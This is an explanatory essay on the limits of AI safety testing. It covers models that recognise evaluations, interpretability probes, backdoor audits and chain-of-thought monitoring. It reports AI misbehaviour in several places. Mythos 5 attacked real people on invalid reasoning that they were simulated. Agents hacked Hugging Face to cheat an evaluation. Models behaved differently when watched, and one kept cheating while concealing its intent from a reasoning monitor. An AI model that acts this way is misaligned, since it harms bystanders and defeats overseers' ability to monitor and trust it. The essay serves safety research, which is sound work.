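A network that reads chest X-rays has a single use, so a hospital can test it on images from its own scanners. Safety standards for aircraft and cars also start from a stated use. But nobody can list in advance every use of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. One person asks it for a recipe, and another gives it access to a company's computers and tells it to fix a fault.

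Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and sees no dangerous behaviour. By the arithmetic used for driverless cars, the developer can be 95% confident that the model behaves dangerously in fewer than 0.1% of conversations like those in the test. A model that has a million such conversations a day could still behave dangerously in almost 1,000 of them, and the 0.1% limit doesn't apply to kinds of conversation the testers never thought of.

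Barez and colleagues add that the usual safety measures, which work on a model's behaviour, are not robust to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has other aims but behaves well during training and testing, so it would pass any test it recognised as a test.

### When a model recognises the test

An X-ray network gives the same output for the same image whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may notice from its input that its situation looks staged. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*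 (2026), adds that AISI found models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% doesn't measure how misleading the tests are. In the worst case, the model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, whatever it did elsewhere. Out of 1,000 tests without a failure, only the 40 in which it suspected nothing would then count as evidence. With 95% confidence, those 40 would put the failure rate below only about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 counted. All 1,000 would count if suspicion made no difference to the model's behaviour. The strength of the evidence therefore depends more on how suspicion changes the model's behaviour than on how often the model suspects a test.

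A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model into simulated copies of the situation. It frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

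Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model knew it was being tested, since a model could mistake a real situation for a test and behave the same way. A model's ability to recognise tests therefore weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour.

### What partial understanding can detect

If a model's behaviour in tests can be misleading, evidence from inside the model might help. Nobody can fully interpret a large model, but a developer may only need to know one thing, such as whether the model is cheating at its task.

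The simplest tool for this is a probe. Researchers record a model's internal activity, a list of numbers a, on many examples that they have labelled as cheating or honest. They then fit a weight for each number and a constant:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing the task properly. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while the model is working. Reward hacking is a practical problem. In July 2026, according to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

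Probes take little extra computation because they use numbers the model has already computed. A newsletter, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first check for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and send only some cases to a check that takes more computation. Suppose a language model takes 1 unit of computation to check a message and a probe takes 0.001. If the probe sends 2% of messages to the language model, the average is 0.021 units per message, about a fiftieth of the computation needed to check every message with the language model.

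However, someone can train a probe with labelled examples and without knowing what any part of the network does. Choosing neurons by what they mean is a better test of whether interpretable parts of a model are useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using models whose weights are public. An AI agent or a simple search picked neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and what they add to the output. The method required no labels or further training.

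| Task | How the chosen neurons compared |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering the model's behaviour | About as good as trained methods |

The first row is a small example of the conflict between interpretability and predictive power. When labelled examples exist, a classifier trained on them usually beats neurons that people chose by reading. But nobody has labelled examples of a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet, so the neurons might work better there.

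Shone and Dunlap also compared every neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had planted hidden behaviours in the retrained models. Some had backdoors, bad behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Others had become badly behaved in general, or had picked up traits from training on another model's output. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

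Shone and Dunlap's result on unlearning is the clearest case of internal evidence correcting a behavioural test. Developers use unlearning to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and usually check whether it worked by asking the model questions. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested lowered the model's scores on such questions but appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

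In these audits, the auditor could compare the model with a clean earlier version, which developers often cannot do. This comparison would not reveal a fault that arose in the original training, because both versions would have it. Faults that researchers plant may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

Finding a signal doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour either. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction taken from a published probe for such backdoors worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor would not know the trigger.

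### Internal evidence in Anthropic's model reports

Developers have started to use evidence from inside a model when deciding whether to release it. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built the tool from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Both are rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about what the model was representing.

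The tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, which no one could have found by reading the model's output. In a separate exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and they are written by a language model. Language models are good at adding plausible details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

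By November 2026 Anthropic was routinely reporting internal signs of test recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models. The figure is lower than AISI's 96% at least partly because Anthropic counted cases where the awareness shaped what the model did, while AISI counted cases where the model considered that it might be being tested.

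cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is a good one. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, which would make the results look too good. It might also become more reckless because it thinks that nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did in July, and then the results would look too bad. Researchers could try to measure the effect by weakening the internal signal and running the same scenarios again. They would have to compare the result with random changes of the same size, given what happened with the backdoors.

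Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where evidence of this kind fits into a larger argument. The report is structured as a safety case, and one of its numbered claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models covered by the report, and the alignment assessment of those models. Taken alone, none of them supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely".

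Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they fail for different reasons. If each of two independent checks had a 20% chance of missing a problem, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if models recognise tests more often than anyone thinks, that would weaken both the assessment of the new model and what Anthropic learned from testing earlier ones. The report lists this possibility among its limitations.

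Anthropic most recently changed its overall risk rating because of behavioural evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the company learned of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Interpretability had helped explain what models were doing in tests, but it had not provided enough assurance to keep the rating at "very low".

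### Amodei and Nanda on how much to expect

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that interpretability had to mature before very powerful AI systems arrived, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or 2027. He wrote that people should not deploy such systems while knowing almost nothing about how they work, and that a model that had learned to deceive would be hard to catch by watching its behavior. He hoped for a check-up, like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

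Amodei had some early evidence. One group at Anthropic deliberately put a fault into a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed about how reliable such a scan could be. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from 2025, he argued that the tools leave too much of a model's computation unexplained. If researchers find no deception, it may still be in the part they can't read, and they have no good way to know how much they are missing. He did not think behavioural tests would be highly reliable either, and he advised using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

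An internal audit can be too unreliable to serve as a final guarantee of safety but still be useful as an extra check. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an audit misses 30%. Using both could cut the share missed from 10% to 3%, if the audit still caught 70% of the models that the tests missed. If the audit missed all of those models, the share would stay at 10%. Audits that can find what a model's outputs do not reveal, as in the case of Claude Opus 4.6, are therefore worth having even when they are unreliable.

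Nanda's team has changed its work to match his view, moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to specific safety problems where it can measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A University of Oxford summary of the survey by Barez and colleagues makes the similarly modest claim that understanding how models work is not a solution to AI safety on its own, but could provide tools for finding hidden behaviours and correcting what models have learned.

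On present evidence, Nanda is right about reliability. Interpretability tools have found particular problems, mostly ones that researchers were looking for or had planted. No one has used them to show that a large model is free of problems. Amodei's deadline has not passed, but the systems he worried about are being developed faster than the scan. Still, his argument for urgency doesn't require a perfect scan. The less developers can trust their behavioural tests, the more even a mediocre scan would help.

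### Prompts that nobody has tried

Researchers also develop their explanations by running models on texts they already have, so testingthewaters wanted Goodfire's neuron descriptions tested on unfamiliar prompts. One purpose of studying mechanisms is to predict harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it, which isn't possible with an explanation that fits only familiar prompts.

A description of a neuron can be accurate for all the text in a large collection and still miss how the neuron responds to a rare phrase that triggers dangerous behaviour. Tigges and colleagues compared some of their results with a collection of 10 billion tokens. If such a phrase occurs once in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, the chance that it appears anywhere in a collection of that size is about 1%.

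testingthewaters also suggests testing explanations on texts to which developers give special weight late in training, such as the instructions that define how a model should behave, and on odd sequences of tokens that are known to make models malfunction. The most capable models raise a further difficulty, since companies don't publish their designs, and outsiders can't check whether findings from open models apply to them. testingthewaters thinks that at least some of the work probably does.

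Internal methods may have an advantage over behavioural tests in finding backdoors. A test can reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger, but the weights that produce the behaviour are always present. Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that look for planted behaviours in those weights. The coverage objection is therefore strongest against descriptions based on a model's responses to a set of texts, and weaker against methods that examine the weights directly, though these are less developed.

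### Reasoning written in words

The most useful means of understanding today's models came from an advance in their capabilities. Developers found that models solve harder problems if they write out their reasoning before answering, and began training them to write these "chains of thought" at length.

Writing out intermediate results helps a model answer accurately because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing a token. Each token becomes part of the model's input, so the next pass can build on it. Asked for 47 × 86, a model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042, without having to hold the whole calculation in its internal activity at once.

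When a problem is too long for a model to solve internally, the model has to write out some of its intermediate results, which a person can then check without special tools. A trained person needed an hour or two to understand a circuit graph for one token of Claude 3.5 Haiku's output, while anyone can read a page of written reasoning in a few minutes. So for a while, the models that performed best on hard problems were also easier to follow in this respect than earlier models.

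Written reasoning also helps other AI systems oversee a model, and in practice they do most of the reading. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In a 2025 study at OpenAI, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

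A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku once worked backwards from a target answer while writing what looked like an ordinary calculation, and Mythos 5 gave invalid written reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed but still recommend reading the reasoning, alongside other safety methods. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

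Several pressures could make a model's written reasoning unreadable or misleading. Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in clear English. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good is worse. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it stopped mentioning cheating in its reasoning but often still cheated. They concluded that developers should avoid this kind of training, even if it means giving up some performance. Engineers could also design models that pass lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words, which might be more efficient but would leave no written reasoning to check.

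The last pressure is capability, because a model that can do more steps internally has less need to write them down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do either in ordinary use.

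### The price of keeping reasoning readable

OpenAI published measurements of what readable reasoning costs in December 2025. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested whether a monitor could work out facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In one kind of test, they added a hint to a question and checked whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. They scored the results as

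monitorability = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, so developers can choose between them. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model was easier to monitor at the same level of ability, but needed more computing in total. They call the extra computing a monitorability tax. If the large model uses 10 units of computing per token and writes 1,000 tokens, and the small one uses 3 units per token and writes 5,000, the small model uses 15,000 units instead of 10,000, a tax of 50%.

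Like OpenAI's networks that keep few weights, this approach requires more computing, so it reduces ability only when the amount of computing is fixed. It would also make users wait longer for an answer, and a smaller model can replace a larger one only on problems it can solve with longer reasoning.

Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces these models, had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale OpenAI had reached. Later work is less encouraging. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to get harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The two groups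 measured different things, so the newer results don't show that OpenAI's were wrong, but they do suggest that the tax will rise. A model that needs written steps to solve a problem produces readable reasoning anyway, but if it can manage without them, the developer has to have it generate extra text that adds little to its performance.

Many of the long tasks that agents carry out probably still require more steps than a model can do without writing them down. According to 凤凰网, AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.
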